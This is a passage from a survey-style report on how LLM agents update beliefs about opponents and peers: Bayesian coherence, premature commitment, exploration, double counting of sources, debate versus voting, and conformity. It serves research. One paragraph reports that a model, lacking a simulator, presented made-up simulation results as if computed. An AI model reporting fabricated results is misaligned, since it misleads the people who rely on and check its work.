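The correct belief changes are also less certain in some games than in others. In the matrix games, the prompt gives each type's strategy, so the correct changes can be calculated. Poker has no such list, so Sobotka and colleagues ask the opponent's own model how likely it would be to make the observed bet with each possible card. They do something similar for clues in The Chameleon. The agent can't see these probabilities, so if it scores badly, it may have predicted the other model's behavior wrongly and then revised its belief sensibly from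 that prediction.

### Beliefs that react less over time

Decoded beliefs began much more coherent than stated ones, but both became less coherent as the games went on. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half of its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. The slope fell as well. For Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games, it was close to 1 in the early rounds and then dropped below 1, meaning the model's beliefs changed too little in response to each new move.

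Under Bayes' rule, an A move carries the same weight in round 20 as in round 2. An agent that tracks only the share of A moves could look roughly Bayesian at first and then react less and less, because the second move can change that share by as much as 50 percentage points but the twentieth can change it by at most 5. The models may be doing this. Sobotka and colleagues describe the task as estimating the opponent's mix of moves and matching it to the closer type.

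Updating too slowly matters less when the agent is already nearly sure of the other player's type. If it is 99% sure of type X, seeing another A should raise that to 99.6%, which will rarely change its best move. Slow updating does more harm when the two types play similarly, because the agent may still be unsure in round 10 and need the later evidence.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more favourable, and models LLM agents as approximately Bayesian learners when they play repeatedly in a stable environment, citing earlier theory and experiments. It also requires that an agent never give zero probability to something the opponent might do.

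A constant slope of 0.5 would be a minor problem, since the agent would still become confident in the right type after about twice as many moves. It would be worse if the agent tracked only the share of A moves, because it would then hold the same belief after 80 As in 100 rounds as after 8 in 10, even though the evidence is much stronger after 100 rounds.

### Large revisions unrelated to the evidence

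A separate experiment found updates that were too large. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared each with two calculated beliefs, one based only on the cards and one that also accounted for what the opponent's actions revealed.

Llama's beliefs were closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions, but by only 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence that the model relied on the cards alone. Its estimate of how likely the opponent was to hold a very weak ("trash") hand was also far too low, at 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, since most poker hands are weak before anyone has bet. An agent with this belief would probably fold too often.

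The model changed its beliefs during play, but the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Their correlation with the correct changes was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large.

This seems to contradict the finding that the same model's updates become too small. But the regression slope depends on both the correlation and the size of the changes:

slope = correlation × (spread of actual changes / spread of correct changes)

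If an agent's belief changes are three to six times as spread out as the correct ones and the correlation between them is 0.06, the slope is only about 0.2 to 0.4. An agent can therefore make large, mostly random revisions and still respond too little to the evidence. The same formula applies to Sobotka and colleagues' results, so when the correlation halves, the slope halves too unless the changes become more spread out. A falling slope means the beliefs follow the evidence less, but they could still be changing a lot.

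### Whether larger models update better

Imran and colleagues found that larger models update their beliefs more consistently, but they did not test the models in games. They measured how likely a model was to name each author as its favourite, then added a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" and measured again. To calculate the correct change, they checked how likely the same model was to produce the added sentence after naming each author. The test covered 6,460 combinations across ten subjects. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families.

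| Model family | Billions of parameters | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.906, but within each family, a model ten times as large had a coefficient only about 0.1 higher. Every slope was below 1, although Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the added sentences were much less likely than the authors' names. Their models were also small and were trained only to predict text, unlike the models people use as agents.

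Models with that further training show a different problem as they get larger, often becoming overconfident. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted each next flip. With no prior information about the coin, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads so far)/(2 + flips so far), or 0.73 after 15 heads in 20 flips. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished better between coins with different biases, but their predictions were often far too close to 0 or 1.

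Another of their tasks resembles identifying an opponent's type. The model reads a user's film ratings, infers which of four types the user is, and predicts the rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. An agent in a game needs to do both, because its best move depends on what the opponent will do next.

Sobotka and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters gives only modest evidence that larger models are more accurate. The 32-billion model was the most accurate on average, but the 8-billion model beat the 14-billion one on some of the hidden quantities.

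More capable models don't always respond more to evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave recent models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. The evidence typically multiplied the odds a model assigned to the true answer by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning, but by only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. The smaller change isn't necessarily a mistake, because weak evidence should have little effect.

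### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers has a much larger effect. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks. One was 20 Questions. In the other, the model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. For the protein task, the prompt gave the starting probabilities and a full mathematical description of how each protein behaves, which is all the model needed to apply Bayes' rule.

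Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability over 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the correct beliefs in the simpler protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

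In one protein example, two candidates were still plausible after the first experiment, with correct probabilities of 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma gave 64.3% and 35.7%, about 17% of the correct change in log-odds. It gave the correct probabilities exactly when it used reasoning. Gemma picked the right protein both times, so a test that counted only correct guesses would not have shown the improvement.

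A harder version of the protein task required calculations with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it gave zero probability to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran a simulation, and its answers were close to correct.

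Showing a model its earlier answers may also help. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers usually broke the rules of probability. In a single conversation, Gemma's answers did so in only one of 30 cases and Gemini's in 10%. Most game experiments ask an agent for its belief each round without showing its previous answers. An agent that kept a record of its probabilities might revise them more consistently.

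Reasoning also helps in games, but it doesn't remove the problem. Sobotka and colleagues measured the stated beliefs of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of which came out in March 2026, in the matrix games. All three showed the same fall in coherence and slope as the open-weight models, though it was slower in GPT-5 and Claude, the two that reasoned before answering. Some of the fall may come from rounding, since a model that states 100% in round 8 can't go higher in round 9.

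These matrix games give the agent each type's exact strategy. With a real counterpart, the agent has to guess how likely each kind of player would be to make a given move, and calculating more accurately won't correct a bad guess. Reasoning may also make the result worse. In the games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, reasoning helped the model identify most opponent types, but tit-for-tat was easier to identify from the model's activations before it had reasoned. A model can commit to a wrong hypothesis early in its chain of thought and then build on it.

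Opponents who learn make the task even harder. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which some opponents form beliefs about the agent and try to predict its next move. The agent's choices then affect both the evidence it sees and how its opponent will play, so a pattern it has correctly identified may disappear once the agent starts to exploit it.

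## Settling too early on a wrong view of the other player

An agent commits prematurely when it settles on a hypothesis before the evidence supports it and then doesn't reconsider. An agent whose updates shrink over the rounds can still reach the right answer if it sees enough moves, but one that has stopped considering alternatives may never reach it, especially if its own moves prevent contrary evidence from appearing.

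### Reading the belief after every sentence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for this in the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of the five opponent types. The researchers split its reasoning in each round into sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked the model which type it was facing and which move it would make, and recorded the probability of each answer.

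In one round against an opponent playing the "always cooperate" strategy, the model spent its first ten sentences restating the prompt. Its belief in the correct opponent type began to rise around the eleventh, where it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round. The belief then fluctuated while the model reread the record, and settled around sentence 34. About five sentences later, its probability of defecting rose sharply. Removing the eleventh sentence changed the model's predictions for later sentences.

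The table shows the results for all the games, before the model had reasoned and after it had finished.

| Opponent | Type identified: before | After | Probability of best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

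Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperating with everyone, and afterwards towards defecting against everyone. Defecting is usually the best move, except against tit-for-tat. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe tit-for-tat as the one case where the model does better without reasoning, but this is true only of its moves, since its identification of tit-for-tat barely changed.

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final answer misidentified the opponent, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one game, its belief that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat was close to 100% from about sentence 50 to sentence 67 of its reasoning. It then reconsidered one of its own defections, from round 3, and reasoned its way out of the correct answer within eight sentences.

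That percentage probably overstates how often the model identified its opponent's strategy. Its answer kept changing, and it named tit-for-tat about half the time before it had done any reasoning, so its answer would be right at some point in most long chains of thought. A useful comparison would be how often it named tit-for-tat at some point when facing the other opponents.

Within a single round against tit-for-tat, the model typically settled on a belief late, 88% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 29% against always defect. Its commitment was clearer across rounds. As a game went on, it expressed confusion less often and grew more confident whether or not its belief was true. Against tit-for-tat, its average belief in the right type fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

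### How a wrong belief produces its own evidence

The model sees its recent moves but not its earlier reasoning, so a wrong belief can carry over to the next round only through the moves it led to. Against tit-for-tat, those moves are enough to sustain the belief. If the model suspects hostility and defects, tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and the record then seems to confirm the suspicion.

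Such a suspicion formed in round 17 of another game. The model briefly considered tit-for-tat, but within the first 6% of its reasoning it turned to the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and it eventually defected. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that estimates which words the activations are pushing the model towards. The method detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the word appeared in the text. The idea was apparently present early, but this doesn't prove that it caused the defection.

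Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the other player is using tit-for-tat, always defect or a grim trigger that the agent has already set off. An agent that thinks all three are equally likely is reading the evidence correctly, but it can still make a mistake by failing to test them.

The agent can cooperate once, then defect in the next round while it waits for the reply. If the opponent cooperates in that next round, it is tit-for-tat, and the agent can return to cooperation for good. With a continuation probability of 0.7, this plan earns an average of about 6.9 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 3.3 for continued defection. Against the other two opponents, it loses one point relative to continued defection. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks tit-for-tat is more than about 22% likely, but an agent that is confident in a wrong view of its opponent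 won't try it.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one medium-sized model and did not try to reverse the commitment by changing the model's reasoning or activations. We therefore don't yet know whether its growing confidence causes the repeated defection.

There is evidence of a similar tendency outside games. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 on event forecasts, acceptance decisions for academic papers, and questions of value from an online debating forum. They used the fact that a Bayesian agent can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expected to become more confident after thinking further, it should be more confident already. The researchers therefore fitted this line to many cases:

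change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

For a Bayesian agent, M should be about 0. If a model's 70% beliefs rise to 80% on average and its 30% beliefs fall to 20%, M is 0.5. The model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. They found it across models, subjects and prompts, and identified chain of thought as one of the techniques more prone to it.

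A positive M could also come from a model that starts out too cautious and corrects itself. But where the true answers were known, higher M scores were associated with less accurate beliefs, which suggests that the added confidence was often undeserved. The study measured beliefs by having a second model read the reasoning and rate it, so the ratings measure how confident the text sounds.

### Opponents that look identical

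Tirapongprasert and colleagues' results for grim trigger are hard to interpret, because a grim trigger player plays exactly like one that always cooperates until the other player defects. The model's average belief in the right type was only 18% to 29%, depending on the stage of the game. But the correct figure is only about a third if the model starts with equal beliefs and sees only mutual cooperation.

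The model often defected early, with a probability of 63% in the first ten rounds. Grim trigger's switch from cooperating to defecting identifies it fairly well, but ten rounds later the prompt no longer includes that switch. If both players have defected ever since, the opponent again looks like it is playing always defect.

The 88% score for best moves against grim trigger is misleading for a related reason. Once the agent has set off the trigger, defection is the best move for the rest of the game. An agent that defects in all thirty rounds therefore makes the best move in 29 of them, but it earns 34 points instead of the 90 it would earn by cooperating throughout.

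Suppose instead that the agent has seen only cooperation and tests why the other player cooperates. It defects once, then cooperates until the replies show which type of player it faces, which takes at most two rounds. From then on, it plays its best response to that type. The table compares this test with cooperating throughout.

| Opponent | Cooperate, δ = 0.7 | Test, δ = 0.7 | Cooperate, δ = 0.99 | Test, δ = 0.99 |
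|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 15.3 | 300 | 498 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 9.9 | 300 | 299 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 6.1 | 300 | 102 |

If the three types are equally likely, the test gains slightly on average at a continuation probability of 0.7 and roughly breaks even at 0.99. In the longer game, the agent stakes about 198 points on whether the opponent is always cooperate or grim trigger. An agent that never tests may therefore be choosing reasonably, even though it never learns which type it is playing. But it would be wrong to report 95% confidence in always cooperate when nothing it has seen favours that type over grim trigger.

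### Exploration and regret

Exploring another agent means choosing an action partly for what its response will reveal. Long before LLM agents existed, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* that exploration significantly improved a program that learned models of its rivals in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But a survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), warns that exploratory actions can change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways, and that how much they will hurt the exploring agent in the long run is unknown beforehand. Programs can look ahead to estimate what an action would reveal, but the calculation grows exponentially, so this is impractical in complex settings.

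The usual measure of poor exploration is regret, the payoff an agent lost by not following the best alternative. The simplest version holds the other player's moves fixed, which makes it badly inaccurate when opponents react. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) addresses this problem. For example, an agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for thirty rounds earns 90 points. If tit-for-tat's moves are held fixed at cooperation, constant defection would have earned 150 points, so the agent's regret is 60. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned 34 points.

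A better way to measure regret is to replay the whole game, including the opponent's reactions. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (2022) measures regret this way and shows why low regret can be unattainable. For example, one possible partner cooperates as long as the agent plays the first of its two actions, but switches permanently to a bad response if the agent ever plays the second. Another partner does the same with the actions swapped. The agent has to move before it has any evidence about which partner it faces, and either action would permanently end cooperation with one of them. A cautious agent could well behave like these partners, falling back on a safe, unhelpful strategy after one surprise.

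### When language models choose whom to rely on

Exploration is much safer when the other agents don't retaliate. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested this case by having a model delegate simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In each round the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, along with a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

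Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. In most runs they sent almost all the questions to one peer, often the worse one. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because even an agent that asked each peer 25 questions would see the worse one do at least as well in over a quarter of runs. The evidence is stronger in a version where one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen still frequently gave nearly every question to the worse peer. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it still often settled on one peer after little testing.

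An agent can get stuck like this without misreading anything. Choi and colleagues prove this using a rule that tries every peer once and then always picks the one with the best record. Suppose one peer is right 75% of the time and another 25%. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the better peer gets its first question wrong and the worse one gets its first question right. The better peer's record is then 0%, and the worse one's stays above that, so the rule never picks the better peer again. On average, the agent gets half a correct answer less per round than it would by picking the better peer, for the rest of the task.

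The standard remedy adds a bonus for uncertainty. A rule called Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB, picks the peer with the highest value of:

success rate + √(log t / n)

Here t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has asked that peer. Suppose that in round 12 peer A has been right once in two attempts and peer B six times in ten. A scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61 and B scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10, so the agent asks A again despite A's poorer record. A's bonus shrinks as the agent asks it more often.

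Choi and colleagues then tested whether Qwen could apply this rule, with peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen chose the worse peer for most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. Putting the formula in the prompt cut this to 23%. When a calculator worked out the exploration scores and Qwen only had to pick a peer, the share of such runs fell to zero, so part of Qwen's difficulty was arithmetic.

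### Building exploration into a group

Choi and colleagues built a system called MACE for groups of models that consult each other. It estimates how much consulting each possible partner would help, based on the partner's past usefulness, how much its answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's, and the stage of the discussion. It then adds an uncertainty bonus like the one in UCB, and the software, rather than the model, picks the partner.

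They tried it on three sets of questions. In HotpotQA, ten copies of Qwen each held one passage, and the answer required only two of the passages. In MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), the group was GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the group's average accuracy after its last round of discussion, while it was still exploring.

| Questions | Models choose, with a prompt to explore | Random partner | MACE |
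|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.6% | 27.3% | 31.3% |
| MATH-500 | 61.8% | 56.1% | 64.5% |
| GPQA | 43.4% | 47.5% | 54.0% |

The models' own choices were worse than random ones on two of the three. MACE also kept its lead on new questions after the researchers froze what it had learned. The bonus seems to matter most, because without it MACE's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 21.0%. However, MACE learns from rewards that depend on the correct answers, which an agent outside a benchmark often won't have.

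On GPQA, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen was a sensible first choice, although Choi and colleagues treat it as an arbitrary early favourite. Before any discussion, Qwen got 35% of the questions right, Llama 28% and Mistral 10%. But after one round of consultation, Mistral got 46% right and Qwen 24%. GPT-5 had settled on the partner that was most accurate at the start and rarely checked the others again.

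Choosing well matters less when the partners are similar. In a stronger group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, MACE's regret was about the same as that of the models' own choices. Its final accuracy on new questions was still higher (77% vs. 72%).

LLM agents also explore too little when they compete. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents chose how much to produce in a shared market. When the prompt told them to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their quantities very slowly, and their final quantities depended on their random first choice.

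An uncertainty bonus is a riskier remedy in such games, because opponents react to what the agent tries. UCB begins by trying every option once, so in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it would defect in one of the first two rounds. An opponent playing grim trigger would then never cooperate with it again.

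## Updating beliefs from what other agents say

Bayes' rule applies to what other agents say as well as to their moves, so the listener has to estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the same statement if it were false. This is often harder than interpreting a move, because the speaker may be mistaken, may gain from being believed, or may be repeating information the listener has already taken into account.

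Suppose a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma promises to cooperate. If players who intend to cooperate always make this promise, and players who intend to defect make it 80% of the time, a listener who thought cooperation was 50% likely should now think it is only 56% likely. Moves can mislead too, but a player usually loses points by making a deceptive move and may lose none by making a false promise.

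### Counting one source three times

Suppose three agents each tell a fourth that its opponent is type X. All three got this from the same report, and such reports are right 65% of the time. If the fourth agent initially gives type X a 50% probability, it should update to 65%. If it treats the three statements as independent, it multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35 three times and ends at 86%. With the same mistake, more agents repeating the report would bring it close to certainty without any new evidence.

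Statements can also be partly independent, for example when agents read the same source but make separate errors in reporting it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence three agreeing reports provide in this case. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the correlation measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together.

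| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Each prompt gave the model a problem of this kind, with the correlation and all the other numbers it needed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, gave the correct probability almost every time. Three models that ran without a reasoning mode gave too much weight to three reports that were perfect copies of each other, which should count as one. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9 reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. Counting them as 5.5 reports would raise a listener's probability from 50% to 97%.

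Telling a model to count each source once can reduce or increase its error, depending on whether the reports are copies. The instruction cut Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were perfect copies, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which made their answers worse whenever the reports were not perfect copies.

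Agents in a real conversation rarely know how correlated the statements they read are, and may not know that the statements share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted far more false claims about invented people when given three reports instead of one, even with a note that the reports had one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. Without it, Gemini accepted 76% of claims backed by three identical reports and 100% of those backed by three differently worded ones. An agent that paraphrases what it has read could therefore be mistaken for a second source.

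### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

In multi-agent debate, several LLM agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, usually for a few rounds. The group then takes the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examined whether the improvement over a single agent comes from the discussion or the vote.

In their mathematical model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer, and gives that answer 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it saw, including its own:

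new belief in the right answer = (a + r) / (S + n)

Here a is the agent's count for the right answer, S is its total count, and r is the number of right answers among the n it saw.

Suppose five agents all start with counts of 3 and 2, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. If four of them answer correctly, everyone's belief rises to 70%. If only two do, it falls to 50%. On average three are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%.

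This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money is also a martingale if every bet is fair. Some debates will lead the agents to the truth and others away from it, but on average the agents will be no more accurate after ten rounds than before the first.

Voting improves accuracy. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with 25 agents this rises to 85%. Choi, Zhu and Li prove that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. In the five-agent example, one round of discussion before the vote lowers the majority's accuracy slightly, to 67%, because the agents come to share a belief and are more likely to be wrong together.

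The agents in this model use Bayes' rule to learn how often agents like them give each answer, not which answer is true. From the second round on, they also count the same evidence twice, because the new answers come from agents who all read the same earlier answers. If each agent adopted the majority's first answer, it would be right 68% of the time. The proof therefore shows that this way of using other agents' answers doesn't help, but leaves open whether a better one would.

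Voting mostly did better than debate in these experiments. Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% correct alone, 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with a vote without discussion. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62%, 70% and 72%. With GPT-4, debate and voting scored within two percentage points of each other on four sets of questions.

The evidence for the martingale itself is weaker. The agents' average accuracy was nearly flat on most question sets, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic between the first and fifth rounds of debate. Measuring from the first round also leaves out the effect of the first exchange. Qwen got 81% of arithmetic questions right alone, but the average agent got 54% right in round 1.

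### How real agents break the assumptions

In the simplest version of the model, the agents start with the same beliefs, see everyone's answers and give each answer equal weight. They learn only from the answers, not from the arguments for them.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested the equal weighting with three open-weight models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. They relabelled another agent's response as the listener's own earlier response, without changing the text. This made the odds that the listener would choose that answer over its original one two to four times as high. Arguments also mattered, moving Qwen3.5-9B about twice as much as bare answers did.

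Debate can be useful if agents give more weight to correct answers than to wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the average belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence is correlated with correctness.

Agents also differ in how easily others persuade them. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired seven open-weight models and showed each one an opposing answer with an explanation. How far a model shifted toward the opposing answer depended more on which model was listening than on which was speaking. Gemma 3 27B almost always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, yet it was the easiest to persuade. In about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the listener became more confident in its original answer. The counting rule can't explain this, because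 under that rule a vote for a different answer never strengthens an agent's belief in its own.

A single model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were overconfident in answers they had already chosen. But the models also gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, which a Bayesian agent would not do.

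Even with these departures, repeated discussion makes agents' errors more alike, as the model predicts. Batra and colleagues express this as the number of independent voters that three agents are worth:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered the question alone. In three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common than among agents working alone.

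Discussion is more useful when agents have different information to share. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of 12 and 23 copies of gpt-oss-120b identify a film from three candidates. In each round, every agent received a new private clue, such as "crime", and then read its neighbours' probabilities. Over 15 rounds, the agents converged on the right film. Their beliefs closely followed a formula that applies Bayes' rule to each clue and then averages the neighbours' beliefs.

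### Belief spread among 48 agents

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) studies who influences whom in a larger group. In its simulation, CoevolveSim, 48 agents judge whether a medical statement, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", is correct, incorrect or neither. In each of ten rounds, an agent sees how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure in the previous round, along with those neighbours' roles, such as physician or mathematician.

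The simulation covers four kinds of group, 32 networks and 20 statements, for 2,560 runs. (Savcisens and colleagues had reported 1,280 in July 2026.) Half the networks connect agents at random, and the other half are small-world networks, which can combine tight local clusters with short paths between distant agents.

The simplest groups consisted of copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the same role. They started in complete agreement, but their 48 identical answers amounted to one opinion. Giving the copies random roles roughly doubled how much their beliefs changed in each round. Most of these changes later reversed, so consensus, the share of agents giving the most common answer, rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points. It also had little room to rise, because 65% of the groups with random roles started in complete agreement too.

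Using different models had a larger effect. When Savcisens and colleagues replaced most of the copies with 14 versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned for fields such as medicine and chemistry, consensus started at about 70% and rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Matching each agent's role to its specialty made no detectable difference. The shape of the network had only a modest effect, with consensus rising somewhat more in the random networks.

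Some agents in the mixed groups were consistently more influential than others, but these differences explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation in influence. The main results measure agreement, not accuracy, so a rise in consensus doesn't mean the groups came closer to the truth.

### Giving in to peers and ignoring correct ones

Agents often change their answers without being influenced, which makes conformity hard to measure. To account for this, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that saw their peers' answers with the same agents reconsidering alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

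Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29% to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had said. These switches corrected 349 errors, introduced 295 new ones and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases.

The table compares how often agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one with how often they adopted a peer's right answer. Hao and colleagues adjusted both rates for how many peers supported the agent's original answer.

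| What the agent saw | Right agents who switched to a wrong answer | Wrong agents who switched to an available right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24% | 33% |
| Answers and reasoning | 32% | 40% |

When at least one agent had the right answer, seeing peers' answers therefore helped more often than it harmed, but most wrong agents still didn't adopt the right answer. Among the wrong agents that had kept the same answer when working alone, about half had no correct peer to learn from.

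The agents seemed to mostly follow the majority. When Hao and colleagues controlled the answers of four peers, the agents' accuracy was 6% with no correct peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. Following the majority is reasonable if the peers are independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

Seeing peers' reasoning did not improve the group's final decision. The majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents saw their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens. These rates may not apply to other models, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

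An agent that gives in to its peers may still keep its original belief. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave wrong answers to two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. In three of the four models tested, the activations of agents that gave in still contained their original first step (Spain, in this example). Other agents that read only the final answer would count it as one more independent vote for the majority.

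## Acting against one's own beliefs

An agent can also act against its beliefs without giving in to peers. In a game, it can judge the other player correctly and then pick a move that would only make sense against a different player.

The belief–action gap is the expected payoff an agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. It measures errors of choice separately from errors of judgement, because it doesn't depend on whether the belief is accurate.

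### Calculating the gap

Suppose an agent and another player each choose A or B, and the agent earns these payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 3 | 2 |

The agent believes the other player will choose A with probability 0.9. Playing A then earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 on average, and playing B earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If the agent plays B, its belief–action gap is 3.6 − 2.9 = 0.7.

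An agent that knew the other player's move in advance would do better still. It would answer A with A and B with B, for an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. Knowing the move is therefore worth another 0.2, and the agent that played B falls short of a fully informed one by 0.9:

total shortfall (0.9) = belief–action gap (0.7) + value of knowing the move (0.2)

Okcu, Wang and colleagues use this decomposition in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Separating the two losses is useful because they need different remedies. More evidence about the other player can reduce the 0.2 loss, but an agent that ignores its belief will still lose the 0.7.

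The table shows how these quantities change with the belief.

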